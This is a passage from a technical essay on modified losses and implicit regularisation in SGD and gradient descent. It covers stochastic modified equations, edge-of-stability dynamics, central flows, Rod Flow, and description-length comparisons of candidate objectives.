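Smith and colleagues tested whether the implicit penalty explains why large step sizes give better accuracy on new images. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, constant step sizes and no momentum. In one set of runs, they kept the step size small, at 2⁻⁹, and added an explicit penalty, (λ/4m) Σ|gₖ|², to the loss. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 2⁻⁶. Without the explicit penalty, it was highest at a step size of 2⁻⁶, as we would expect if the benefit of large steps comes from the implicit penalty.

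Without the explicit penalty, the best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With λ = 2⁻⁶, a step size of 2⁻⁸ was best for both. Different batch sizes also gave similar test accuracy when they had the same h/B, or the same λ/B, until the batches became too large.

Another experiment tried to separate the penalty from the noise. The network took n steps of size h/n on each batch instead of one step of size h. To leading order in h, this leaves the noise unchanged but makes the penalty n times weaker. On a different Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy over all step sizes fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, even though the n = 16 runs made 16 times as many updates. This is good evidence that the noise level alone does not explain the benefit. However, shorter steps also change how training behaves near instability, and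 Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations contribute.

All of these are accuracy measurements. They support the claim that the penalty affects what the network learns, but they don't show that flow on the modified loss stays close to the parameters.

### One run with its batches known

If we know which batch comes next, the next step is an ordinary gradient-descent step on Lₖ, and its modified loss is Lₖ + (h/4)|gₖ|². This function changes at every step. To cover two steps with one flow, using batch 1 and then batch 2, the matching procedure gives the correction

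f = −¼(H₁g₁ + H₂g₂) + ¼(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

The first bracket matches Smith and colleagues' formula for m = 2. The second bracket changes sign when we swap the batches, so it cancels in the average. The second bracket also has curl unless H₁ and H₂ commute, so for a known batch order, a modified loss can fail to exist at the first correction, even if both batch losses are quadratic.

For quadratic losses, reversing the order of the steps in an epoch transposes the epoch's Jacobian, so the average over all orders has a symmetric Jacobian. If the eigenvalues of that Jacobian are positive, some quadratic function fits the average exactly at the end of every epoch.

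Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, keep the batch order and get rid of the curl another way. They let the function depend on θ₀, the point where the stretch of steps began. The vector g₁(θ₀) is then a constant, and H₂g₁(θ₀) is the gradient of the dot product g₂·g₁(θ₀). For two steps their modified loss is

L + (h/2)|g|² − (h/2) g₂·g₁(θ₀),

where L is now the average loss on the two batches. The last term makes the function lower where the gradient on batch 2 points the same way as the gradient on batch 1 did. The error after the two steps is of order h³, and a similar formula covers any fixed number of steps. Rosca and Deisenroth leave experiments to future work.

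They also point out that many flows achieve the same order of accuracy once the function may depend on θ₀. In fact, this freedom makes an exact fit trivial, much as letting the function change during a step did. For any number of steps, flow on a linear function of θ with a suitably chosen slope ends where the steps do. The term g₂·g₁(θ₀) may still help explain how batch order affects training, but predictive fit gives no reason to prefer their function to the linear one.

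### The distribution of runs

A flow has no randomness, so it cannot reproduce the spread of many SGD runs. A stochastic modified equation adds a random term. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, use the following equation for sampling with replacement:

dθ = −∇( L + (h/4)|g|² ) dt + √h Σ^½ dW.

W is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement whose change over time t is Gaussian with variance t in each direction. Σ is now the covariance matrix of the batch gradient, which describes how much the gradient varies and in which directions. The last term adds a random displacement over time h with covariance h²Σ, the same covariance as the noise in one SGD step.

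Li and colleagues proved that this equation is accurate to order 2 in the weak sense. This means that if a quantity is sufficiently smooth and doesn't grow too fast, such as a parameter or its square, its average over many SGD runs at a given step differs from its average over solutions of the equation at the corresponding time by at most a constant times h². Strong accuracy would require each solution to stay close to a particular SGD run, which isn't sensible to ask for here because the equation's Brownian motion and SGD's choice of batches are separate sources of randomness.

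The penalty in this equation has no spread part because, when batches are sampled with replacement, the differences between them appear in the noise rather than changing the modified loss as they do with shuffling. Di Giovacchino and colleagues derived the same equation for any method whose random steps are independent and equal the gradient-descent step on average. One example is stochastic coordinate descent, which updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time. These methods share the modified loss L + (h/4)|g|² and differ only in Σ, so the modified loss alone doesn't determine the distribution.

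Neither the penalty nor the noise improves the order of accuracy by itself. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, notes that the equation with noise but no penalty is accurate only to order 1, the same as plain gradient flow. Adding only the penalty to gradient flow also leaves it at order 1, because the variance it misses is of order h. To compare models of the same order, Perko calculated the constants multiplying h in a linear-regression example. The noisy equations were usually more accurate than gradient flow, but the ranking depended on the batch size and on how heavy-tailed the input data were.

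Perko explains that this theory does not cover shuffled SGD, because the remaining batches depend on those already used and not just on the current parameters. Perko proposes a model that replays the same stretch of Brownian motion in every epoch, with its pieces rearranged to imitate reshuffling, but there is still no proof that it approximates shuffled SGD. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) addresses a related problem, the bias in the total gradient over a reshuffled epoch, by adding Gaussian noise of a carefully chosen size.

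Other recent papers extend the approach to more algorithms. *First and Second Order Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent Methods with Momentum* (2025) allows the step size and momentum to change during training. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) expands the updates of Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, up to terms quadratic in the batch noise. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) proves an order-2 result for infinitely many parameters, but it compares the steps of SGD with the steps of a discretised version of the modified equation.

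### Why higher orders are harder

For gradient descent, each new order adds one condition and one unknown, but with noise the conditions outnumber the unknowns. Shardlow's *Modified Equations for Stochastic Differential Equations* studies Euler's method for equations whose noise does not shrink with the step size. Raising the weak accuracy from order 1 to order 2 requires matching five moments of each step (the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θ⁵), but only two functions can be adjusted, the drift and the size of the noise.

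With one parameter, Shardlow found that this is possible if the noise has the same size σ everywhere. Applied to gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of variance σ²h per step, Shardlow's corrected drift is minus the gradient of

L + (h/4)( L′² − σ²L″ ),

where the primes are derivatives with respect to θ. Here the noise does change the modified loss, by lowering it where the curvature is high. The correction also multiplies the size of the noise by 1 + ½hL″, which generally varies with θ. The corrected equation therefore no longer has constant noise, and the method can't be repeated to get the next order. Parabolas are an exception because L″ is constant.

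SGD can be modeled to order 2 even when its noise is not constant, because the noise shrinks with h. A similar obstacle arises at order 3. Unless the batch gradients vary symmetrically about their average, the noise in one step is skewed, with a third moment of order h³. Over the same time, Brownian noise as weak as that in Li and colleagues' equation produces a third moment of only order h⁴. No smooth choice of drift and noise size can make up the difference, so a more accurate model would need a different kind of randomness.

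### Where a long run spends its time

With a constant step size, SGD usually keeps moving the parameters after the model's accuracy has stopped improving. We can then look for a function Ψ that is low where the run spends most of its time. If p is the long-run probability density, Ψ satisfies p ∝ e^(−κΨ), where the constant κ sets the scale. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) calls Ψ a modified loss, but Ψ is not L plus a small correction.

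Ψ can have a very different shape from L, even when L is quadratic. Suppose that along a direction where L has curvature λ, the batch gradient has variance s²λ, so that steeper directions are also noisier. Each step of plain SGD multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − hλ and adds noise of variance h²s²λ. The variance of θ along that direction eventually settles at hs²/(2 − hλ), which is close to ½hs² for every λ as long as hλ is small. The run therefore spreads out about equally in steep and shallow directions, so Ψ is a round bowl even if L is a narrow valley. Making h smaller reduces the spread but doesn't change the shape of Ψ.

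Kunin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for SGD with momentum, assuming a quadratic loss, Gaussian noise with covariance proportional to the Hessian, and negligible weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). With momentum, Ψ also depends on the velocity and is higher when the parameters move in directions of low curvature. After the distribution has settled, the positions and velocities keep circulating along the level sets of Ψ. Gradient flow on Ψ would move downhill instead, so Ψ predicts where the run is likely to be but not where it goes next.

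They tested this by resuming training of a ResNet-18, another image classifier, on ImageNet. In a plane where the curvature in one direction was about six times that in the other, the path spread about equally in both directions. Their formula for the average squared length of a step, with one constant fitted to the data, also matched runs with different step sizes, batch sizes and momentum. However, in all five types of network they examined, the distance from the starting point was still growing after ten more epochs. On a bowl-shaped loss, that distance would level off once the distribution settled, so these runs had probably explored only part of their settled distribution.

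### Two batches, six rows

In an example with one parameter and two batches, the batch losses are L₁ = (3/2)θ² and L₂ = ½(θ − 4)². Their average L has its minimum at θ = 1, with curvature 2. With step size h = 0.1, a step on batch 1 takes θ to 0.7θ, and a step on batch 2 takes θ to 0.9θ + 0.4. An epoch takes θ to 0.63θ + 0.4 if batch 1 comes first and to 0.63θ + 0.28 if batch 2 does. The average over shuffles is 0.63θ + 0.34. When batches are sampled with replacement, the average single step takes θ to 0.8θ + 0.2, the same as a step of full-batch gradient descent.

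Each of these maps has an exact modified loss that is a parabola. The last row of the table instead uses the long-run density of Li and colleagues' equation, with Σ = (θ + 2)².

| What the function predicts | Curvature | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the loss L itself) | 2 | 1 |
| Ends of epochs, batch 1 always first | 2.310 | 1.081 |
| Ends of epochs, batch 2 always first | 2.310 | 0.757 |
| Average at the ends of shuffled epochs | 2.310 | 0.919 |
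| Average with replacement | 2.231 | 1 |
| Long-run density with replacement | not a parabola | 0.870 |

Smith and colleagues' formula gives a curvature of 2.25 and a minimum at 0.933 for the shuffled average, close to the exact values. The minimum for the long-run density lies below 1 because the noise is weaker at smaller θ, so the run spends more time there. This resembles the drift towards less noisy regions that johnswentworth described.

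The two rows with a fixed batch order can describe the same run. If the batches alternate, θ eventually moves back and forth between 0.757 and 1.081. Someone who records θ only after batch 2 would put the minimum at 1.081, and someone who records it only after batch 1 would put it at 0.757.

The long-run standard deviation of θ also differs greatly, from about 0.51 when sampling with replacement to 0.077 at the ends of shuffled epochs. At h = 0.15, each shuffled epoch multiplies the distance between two values of θ by 0.4675. Because this factor is less than a half, the values at the ends of epochs settle onto a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale. Their distribution has no probability density, so shuffled SGD has no long-run function Ψ at this step size, although the average over shuffles still has an exact modified loss.

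## How well do modified losses predict real training runs?

While training is stable, gradient flow on the first modified loss, L + (h/4)|g|², follows a network's path slightly better than gradient flow on L. When the sharpness reaches about 2/h, as it often does in full-batch training, both flows drift away from the network's path. Descriptions that work in this regime have to include an oscillation as well as a position.

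A prediction can fail because of truncation, where we left out terms that would have helped. It can also fail because of the regime, where the step is too large for the curvature and adding more terms doesn't help.

### Tests of the first correction

Barrett and Dherin directly compared paths only for the two-parameter model described earlier, where flow on the modified loss stayed closer to gradient descent than flow on L did. At very large learning rates, gradient descent bounced from peak to peak, and where it landed was sensitive to the starting point.

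For networks, they tested consequences of the penalty instead. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They compared the networks that fitted the training data perfectly, each at the step where its test accuracy peaked. Larger learning rates went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. The gradients also stayed small when they added noise to the weights, which suggests that the loss is flatter around those solutions.

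Their measure of gradient size also fell as networks got larger, but this is weaker evidence. It averages the squared slope over all parameters, and the widest networks have roughly 200 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so the averaging alone could produce some of the fall.

Barrett and Dherin also added an explicit penalty μ|g|² to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, point out a confounder in experiments of this kind. On a parabola, gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature passes 2/h. With an explicit penalty (τ/4)|g|², it becomes unstable at a curvature of

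(√(1 + 4τ/h) − 1)/τ,

which is always lower. For τ = h, the limit is about 1.24/h. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks with such a penalty, the sharpness settled at the lower limit. The explicit penalty may therefore improve accuracy by making training unstable sooner and so forcing it into flatter regions. If so, the improvement is not evidence that the same penalty is at work in ordinary gradient descent. The explicit-penalty runs of Smith and colleagues, described in the previous section, may have the same problem.

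Results from graph networks are also indirect. In the comparison described earlier, removing the penalty on disagreement between batches lowered SGD's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found a drop of 5.8 points with momentum but only 0.1 with Adam, which is within the margin of error. They also measured the penalty at random initialisation for four ways of sampling the graph, and it differed by orders of magnitude. The method with the smallest penalty had the best accuracy on all three large graphs they tested. The size of the penalty therefore does not predict accuracy by itself, even though removing the penalty hurt SGD.

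I think Cohen and colleagues ran the most informative test of the first correction, because it compares paths on an actual network. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent at h = 0.01, and simulated flow on L and on the modified loss. While the sharpness was below 2/h, flow on the modified loss stayed visibly closer to the run and better predicted the training loss, the gradient size and the network's outputs, though flow on L was already close. After the sharpness reached 2/h, both flows moved steadily away from the run. Cohen and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the gap between gradient descent and flow on L to this later stage, and they leave the first correction out of their own model.

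The small error in the stable stage is a truncation error. As we saw earlier, its leading term after one step is ½h²Hg, so the error should grow with |Hg|. Rosca and colleagues found a strong correlation between |Hg| and the one-step gap throughout training, at several learning rates.

### The principal flow

Rosca and colleagues include infinitely many corrections at once by keeping only the terms built from H and g, which are the same multiples of Hⁿg for every loss. Along each eigenvector uᵢ of the Hessian, with eigenvalue λᵢ, these terms add up to the same logarithm as on a parabola. The result is the principal flow:

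dθ/dt = Σᵢ [log(1 − hλᵢ)/(hλᵢ)] (g·uᵢ) uᵢ.

The coefficient in square brackets is −1 for flow on L and −(1 + hλᵢ/2) for flow on the first modified loss. On a quadratic loss, the terms the principal flow omits are all zero, so it is exact at every step size except when hλ = 1, where the logarithm is infinite.

The table compares the flows on a parabola. The middle columns give the factor by which each method multiplies θ in one step.

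| hλ | Gradient descent | Flow on L | Flow with first correction | Principal flow's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 | −1.386 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 | −0.462 + 2.094i |
| 2 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 1.571i |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 | 0.162 + 1.257i |

When hλ is above 1, 1 − hλ is negative and its logarithm is log(hλ − 1) + iπ. The imaginary part rotates θ half a circle around the minimum in the complex plane during each step, so θ reaches the other side without passing through the minimum. This is the half-turn spiral from an earlier section, with the imaginary axis as the second dimension. The real part determines whether the distance from the minimum shrinks or grows, and it changes sign at hλ = 2, where gradient descent becomes unstable.

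The table also shows that the series fails above hλ = 1. There, the actual step multiplies θ by 1 − hλ, which is negative, but any truncation of the series multiplies θ by a positive factor. Adding corrections pushes that factor towards zero, so the one-step error never falls below hλ − 1 times the starting distance from the minimum. At hλ = 2, this lower bound equals the starting distance.

On other losses, the principal flow has its own truncation error because it drops every term with a third or higher derivative. The first term it drops is (h²/12)∇³L[g,g], so its one-step error is of order h³, the same as for the first modified loss. At a given step size, it can still be much closer to the exact flow than the first modified loss is. On the cubic loss θ³/3 at hθ = 0.4, the exact flow has speed 2.514θ². The principal flow gives 2.012θ², the first modified loss gives 1.4θ², and gradient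 flow on L gives θ².

Dropping the third-derivative term also doubles the curl at order h², because the h² term becomes ⅓H²g instead of ⅙H²g plus a gradient, which has no curl. On the earlier example ½x² + ½xy², the curl at (1, 1) rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The principal flow is therefore not, in general, the gradient flow of any modified loss, even where it is real-valued.

Simulating the principal flow requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at every moment, so Rosca and colleagues could run it in full only on small networks. On one of these, its error built up over longer runs when the sharpness exceeded 2/h, probably because the flow can take complex values. On a quadratic, it returns to real values after each whole step, but on other losses it may not. The next step then starts from complex parameters that real training never reaches, where the Hessian can have complex eigenvalues and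 its eigenvectors may not span the space.

They avoided this problem in another test by restarting each flow from the true iterate at every step. The network had five layers of ten units and learned to classify the Iris data, a small set of flower measurements. When the sharpness was around 2/h, the principal flow predicted the next iterate with the smallest error. It also predicted the steps on which the loss rose, whereas the flows on L and on the first modified loss predicted a fall on those steps.

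For a larger image classifier, a VGG network on CIFAR-10, they predicted only the component of the gradient along the sharpest direction after the next step. They assumed that the top eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector stay fixed during the step. The principal flow did substantially better than the other two, although it got worse when the learning rate h and that component were both large. However, under this assumption it just multiplies the old component by 1 − hλ, as a gradient-descent step on a quadratic would. The test is therefore good evidence that the loss is roughly quadratic over one step, but it doesn't check the continuous path between iterates.

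On the banana function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, the principal flow tracked gradient descent for many steps when the sharpness was close to 2/h, but failed to track it when the sharpness was far above 2/h. Adding back the dropped term −(h²/12)∇³L[g,g] recovered the general course of the run. Truncation therefore caused this part of the failure, even though the step size was outside the range where the series converges.

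### The edge of stability

In full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/h and then hover there. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the later stage the edge of stability. With squared-error losses, the sharpness stays near 2/h for the rest of training, but with cross-entropy it often falls towards the end.

At the edge, hλ is about 2 in the sharpest direction. The series for a quadratic already diverges at hλ = 1, so a run leaves the range of convergence well before it reaches the edge. Yet Cohen and colleagues found that flow on L remains a good approximation until the sharpness reaches 2/h. The table suggests this is because gradient descent and flow on L both get near the valley floor within a few steps, so it matters little that the flow misses the jumps from side to side. At hλ = 1.5, gradient descent halves its distance from the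 floor at each step while jumping across it, and flow on L shrinks the distance without jumping. At hλ = 2, gradient descent no longer shrinks the distance at all.

Using a smaller step size h doesn't necessarily avoid the edge of stability. In *Rod Flow*, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/h in runs with three different step sizes. The guarantees of backward error analysis assume that the curvature stays bounded as h shrinks. In these runs, smaller steps led to higher curvature, so h times the sharpness ended up near 2 at all three step sizes.

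On a parabola, curvature above 2/h makes gradient descent diverge. In networks it usually doesn't, because the oscillation itself lowers the sharpness. Suppose θ is displaced by a distance q from a central point c, along the sharpest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at θ is

g(c + qu) = g(c) + qSu + ½q²∇S(c) + terms in q³ and above.

As θ jumps from side to side, q changes sign and the second term averages out. The third doesn't, because q² is never negative. On average, the steps therefore move c down the slope of S as well as the slope of L. The oscillation grows when S is above 2/h, which pushes S down, and dies away when S is below 2/h, which lets S rise again.

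This explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/h. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor *Rod Flow* explains progressive sharpening, the earlier rise toward that value.

### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues stop trying to predict each iterate and predict the smoothed path instead. When one direction is at the edge, their central flow is

dθ/dt = −g − ½σ²∇S,

where θ now stands for the centre and σ² is the average of q². They choose σ² so that the two terms have cancelling effects on S, which keeps it at 2/h:

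σ² = −2(g·∇S)/|∇S|².

For example, take L = ½ab² − a, with parameters a and b. Along the line b = 0, the sharpness is a, and gradient flow on L increases a forever. The central flow stops at a = 2/h, where the formula gives σ² = 2. With h = 0.1, this means a = 20 and b = ±√2. Gradient descent has exactly this cycle, stepping from (20, √2) to (20, −√2) and back. If a run starts near the cycle, it circles around it, with a alternately above and below 20, and the circles slowly widen.

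When several directions are at the edge, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². It must keep every eigenvalue of the Hessian at or below 2/h, involve only directions whose eigenvalue is exactly 2/h, and have no negative variances. These conditions determine Σ uniquely, but finding it requires solving a small optimisation problem at every moment. When all the eigenvalues are below 2/h, Σ is zero and the central flow is gradient flow on L.

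In a small vision transformer trained at h = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue joined it at about step 3,600. The run stayed close to the central flow but kept moving away from the flow on L. During a period with three directions at the edge, the central flow also predicted the average squared oscillation in each, although the individual oscillations looked erratic. Cohen and colleagues build the threshold into the flow, so it is not a prediction. The size of the oscillations does test the flow, because no constant in the formula was fitted to them.

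Central flows reportedly predict training accurately on several types of network, including convolutional networks, transformers and recurrent networks. All the runs used full-batch training on about 1,000 examples or fewer, with smooth activation functions rather than ReLU. The derivation is informal, so the case for central flows rests on these experiments.

The predictions get worse as the learning rate increases. On some problems, omitting higher-order terms makes Σ slightly wrong, and the error accumulates. This is a truncation error in an expansion in the size of the oscillation, not the step size. Large spikes can also make the flow deviate from the real training run, because averaging assumes that the oscillation is fast and fairly regular. Both kinds of error seem to be more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

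The central flow descends a single function, L. At the edge, it is equivalent to following −g after removing the part that would raise the sharpness. This direction never points uphill, so L cannot rise along the path. We could also describe the flow with one modified loss that equals L wherever the sharpness is at most 2/h and is infinite everywhere else. The step size then sets the maximum sharpness, whereas in L + (h/4)|g|² it sets the strength of a penalty.

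This function describes the centre, not the iterates. Because the iterates sit on the sides of the valley, their average loss is higher than the loss at the centre by about 1/h times the sum of the oscillation variances. In the example above, the loss is −20 at the centre and 0 at both iterates. Cohen and colleagues found that L along the central flow plus this variance term closely matched the smoothed training loss.

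### Rod Flow

*Rod Flow* replaces averaging over many steps with averaging over two. Its centre c is the midpoint of two consecutive iterates, and δ is half the difference between them, so the iterates are c − δ and c + δ. Write g₋ and g₊ for the gradients at these two ends. In one step of gradient descent, the centre moves by exactly

−(h/2)(g₊ + g₋).

At the edge δ changes sign at every step, so no smooth path can follow it. The matrix δδᵀ is the same for δ and −δ, and it changes in one step by exactly

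(h²/4)(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − 2δδᵀ.

*Rod Flow* turns these two rules into differential equations. It applies the first correction of backward error analysis to the centre but not to δδᵀ, on the grounds that δδᵀ settles quickly to a value set by the centre.

The correction is more useful for the centre than for the iterates because the centre barely oscillates. On a parabola, the midpoint of consecutive iterates θ and (1 − hλ)θ is (1 − hλ/2)θ. At hλ = 2 this is zero, so the centre stays at the minimum while the iterates alternate between θ and −θ.

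The equation for the centre turns out to involve a familiar modified loss. If we hold δ fixed and define L̄(c) as the average of L(c + δ) and L(c − δ), the centre follows gradient flow on

L̄ + (h/4)|∇L̄|².

This is Barrett and Dherin's modified loss with L averaged over the two ends of the rod. But δ changes, and the function changes with it.

The centre and the oscillation do not together follow the gradient of any single function, at least with the usual Euclidean metric. On a parabola, the oscillation's rate of change depends on the centre's position, but the centre's velocity does not depend on the oscillation's size. These two influences would be equal in a gradient flow. The average loss L̄ can also rise. On a parabola with hλ above 2, L̄ correctly grows with the oscillation, because gradient descent diverges there.

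Unlike the central flow, *Rod Flow* derives the 2/h threshold from its equations. On a parabola with the centre at the minimum, the oscillation shrinks when hλ is below 2 and grows when it is above 2. The rate matches gradient descent only approximately. At hλ = 2.2, the squared oscillation grows by a factor of 1.44 per step under gradient descent and about 1.52 under *Rod Flow*.

It also correctly predicts the size of a settled oscillation. For L = ½Sθ² − ¼Qθ⁴, with Q positive and S a little above 2/h, it predicts an oscillation about the minimum with squared amplitude (S − 2/h)/Q, which matches gradient descent exactly. For example, with h = 0.1, S = 21 and Q = 1, gradient descent alternates between θ = 1 and θ = −1.

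On L = √(1 + x²y²), whose minima lie along the two axes and get sharper away from the origin, the ends of *Rod Flow*'s rod closely matched the actual iterates, while the central flow's path ran between the iterates and their average. On a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, the two flows were about equally accurate, and both were orders of magnitude closer to the averaged run than gradient flow on the original loss. *Rod Flow* did better than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat worse on the other two.

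These comparisons began only after each run had settled at the edge of stability, so they left out the stage when the sharpness first reaches 2/h and the gradient often spikes. It isn't clear that more corrections or a better average would help there, because both flows rely on something about the run changing smoothly.

*Rod Flow* takes less compute to simulate than the central flow because it requires only gradients and Hessian-vector products. Expanding its gradients about the centre and dropping smaller terms gives an equation for the centre much like the central flow's. The agreement between the two methods is therefore less surprising than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

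### Predicting which solution SGD selects

A modified loss can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the path. *Learning the identity* uses one to predict where SGD ends up when many solutions have the same loss. Its case study is a very simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B, and learns to reproduce the input from noisy copies of it. Any invertible A works if B is its inverse. Flow on L would stop at the first solution it reached, whereas SGD keeps drifting among the solutions.

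The study adds to L a penalty of h/4 times the average squared size of the batch gradient. Suppose the noise in one direction has variance v, and A stretches that direction by a factor a, so that B shrinks it by the same factor. Among the perfect solutions, the penalty for that direction is proportional to

a² + v/a²,

which is smallest when a is the fourth root of v. (This assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions and noise with an average variance of 1.) A direction with noise variance 1/16 should therefore end up with a = ½.

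SGD followed this rule closely. The experiment used 16 directions, whose noise variances spanned a factor of 100, and nine combinations of learning rate and batch size, with ten runs of each. The average relative error between the predicted AᵀA and its average over the last quarter of each run was between 0.005 and 0.048, depending on the combination. If A were the identity matrix, the most obvious solution, the error would be 0.585.

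The modified loss also predicted an effect of how the weights are parameterized. A and B can each be written as the identity plus a weight matrix. If each weight matrix is a product of two trainable matrices, the network can represent the same functions, but the penalty is smallest when all the weights are zero. In a test with equal noise in every direction, the weights' contribution to the output, relative to the size of the input, fell to 0.0016 with the products and stayed at 0.91 without them. With ReLU activations, which the theory doesn't cover, the values were 0.0028 with the products and 0.87 without them.

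With a single input and output, the network is the two-parameter model from before, and we can calculate the drift exactly. An SGD step on one example multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4h²x²r², where x is the input and r is the error. (The 4 appears because this loss is r² instead of ½r².) In Barrett and Dherin's version, the drift stops when r reaches zero. Here label noise keeps r away from zero, so a² − b² keeps shrinking until a and b have the same size, which is where SGD ended up.

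The prediction was less accurate when the inputs also varied more in some directions than in others and those directions did not line up with the noise. In a two-dimensional test with the two sets of directions at 45° to each other, the error was larger than when they lined up, and it grew as the variances became more unequal. Reducing the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.005, with correspondingly longer runs, did not remove the error.

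If the error came from leaving out higher powers of h, we would expect it to shrink with h, but it remains. These runs were also not at the edge of stability. The study does not explain the discrepancy. I suspect the cause is the penalty itself, which comes from averaging the modified losses of individual batches. Each batch in these runs is a fresh, independent sample. For such batches, as the previous section described, the modified loss for the average step is L + (h/4)|g|², and the differences between batches appear only in the noise. The term (h/4)|g|² is zero at every perfect solution, so it cannot determine which one training reaches. That probably depends on the noise acting together with the changing curvature of L, and the averaged penalty may match their effect only when the inputs and the noise are aligned.

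## How should accuracy be weighed against simplicity?

A more detailed description of training usually predicts it better, but the predictive-fit criterion doesn't determine how much extra accuracy justifies an extra term. One way to weigh accuracy against simplicity is to measure both in bits. A two-part code first describes a model, then gives the corrections that turn the model's predictions into the actual data. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the basic rule, which is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes the combined length of the two parts.

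### The price of an extra term

For the same parabola with hλ = 0.5, suppose we want to record each iterate to a precision of 2⁻²⁰ times the size of the previous one, or about one part in a million. From θ = 1, gradient descent goes to 0.5, and flow on L predicts 0.607. Correcting the prediction means recording a difference of about 112,000 units of 2⁻²⁰, which takes about 16.8 bits. At the next step the iterate, the error and the unit have all halved, so the correction takes about 16.8 bits again.

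Writing down each iterate with no model at all would take 20 bits, so flow on L saves only 3.2 bits per step. (In a code of this kind, *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) uses whichever is shorter for each data point, the correction or the point itself.)

In the table, stating each correction term takes 50 bits, which is an arbitrary figure. The table leaves out the bits for L, h and the starting point because every candidate needs them. It also leaves out small contributions, such as the sign of each correction.

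| Candidate | Bits to state the extra detail | Bits of correction per step | Total for 10 steps | Total for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow on L | 0 | 16.8 | 168 | 16,769 |
| Flow with one correction | 50 | 15.2 | 202 | 15,224 |
| Flow with two | 100 | 13.8 | 238 | 13,880 |
| Flow with three | 150 | 12.5 | 275 | 12,632 |
| Flow on L times 1.386 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Gradient-descent step on L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

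Among the first four rows, the first correction is worth including once the run reaches 32 steps, the second at 36 and the third at 39. Further terms each save at least one bit per step until about the fifteenth, when the error drops below half a unit and there is nothing left to correct. (On most other losses the series diverges, so adding terms beyond the best truncation makes both parts of the code longer.) The preferred function therefore depends on the length of the run, and the same algorithm would have L as its objective in a run of 30 steps and the first modified loss in a run of 35.

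The penalty of 50 bits may also be far too large. Miyagawa's formula gives each correction in terms of the earlier ones, so a program that contains the formula can produce a long truncation with only a few extra bits to specify how many corrections to compute. However, the corrections are defined by matching the update rule, so the program must also contain that rule, which already predicts every step perfectly.

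The fifth row shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of code. Instead of deriving corrections, we can write the exact multiplier, 1.386, as a binary number. Each extra digit adds one bit to the total once and saves about one bit at every step, until 18 binary places remove the need for corrections. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the precision chosen for a model's parameters affects this trade-off. One multiplier is enough here because the loss is a parabola with one parameter. A quadratic with a million different curvatures would need a million multipliers.

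The same paper describes the prequential code, which predicts each data point from the earlier ones and counts the bits needed to correct the prediction. It doesn't encode the model's parameters, so we don't have to choose a precision for them. This code may measure predictability better, but it doesn't include an explicit statement of the model, which is the part we wanted to read as the objective.

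### When discrete steps can compete

The last row of the table needs no corrections because the update rule is the process that produced the data. Suppose some other function F also fits when we take discrete steps on it. For every θ in a region,

next θ = θ − h∇F(θ), and so ∇F(θ) = (θ − next θ)/h = g(θ).

F and L have the same gradient everywhere in the region, so if the region is connected, F equals L plus a constant. This gives the uniqueness that flows lacked. The argument assumes no smoothness beyond the existence of the gradient. It holds at any sharpness, including at the edge of stability, and even when no exact modified loss exists.

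In the parabola example, a discrete step with h = 0.5 moves θ from 1 to 0.5, so the slope at 1 must be 0.5/0.5 = 1, which is the slope of ½θ². A discrete step on the exact modified loss 0.693θ² would move θ to 0.307 instead. Correcting that error takes 17.6 bits, more than plain flow on L needs.

If we don't know the step size h, we can recover only the product hF, since a step of 0.5 on L and a step of 0.25 on 2L give the same update. If we see one run rather than the whole update map, we learn the gradient only at the points the run visited.

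Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, use the same idea to infer what a learning agent is trying to achieve. They assume that the agent takes gradient steps to increase its expected total reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between the observed updates and the updates those weights would produce. When the agent's parameters, the features' gradients and the learning rates are all known, the weights have a closed-form solution, which is unique if a certain matrix is invertible. Restricting the reward to a few features makes it possible to identify the reward from a short run.

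When the learning rates are unknown, Ramponi and colleagues alternate between estimating them and estimating the reward weights. The fit depends only on the products of the rates and weights, so the data do not determine the overall scale of the reward. An observer who sees only the agent's actions must first estimate the agent's parameters, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) identifies this as the main difficulty.

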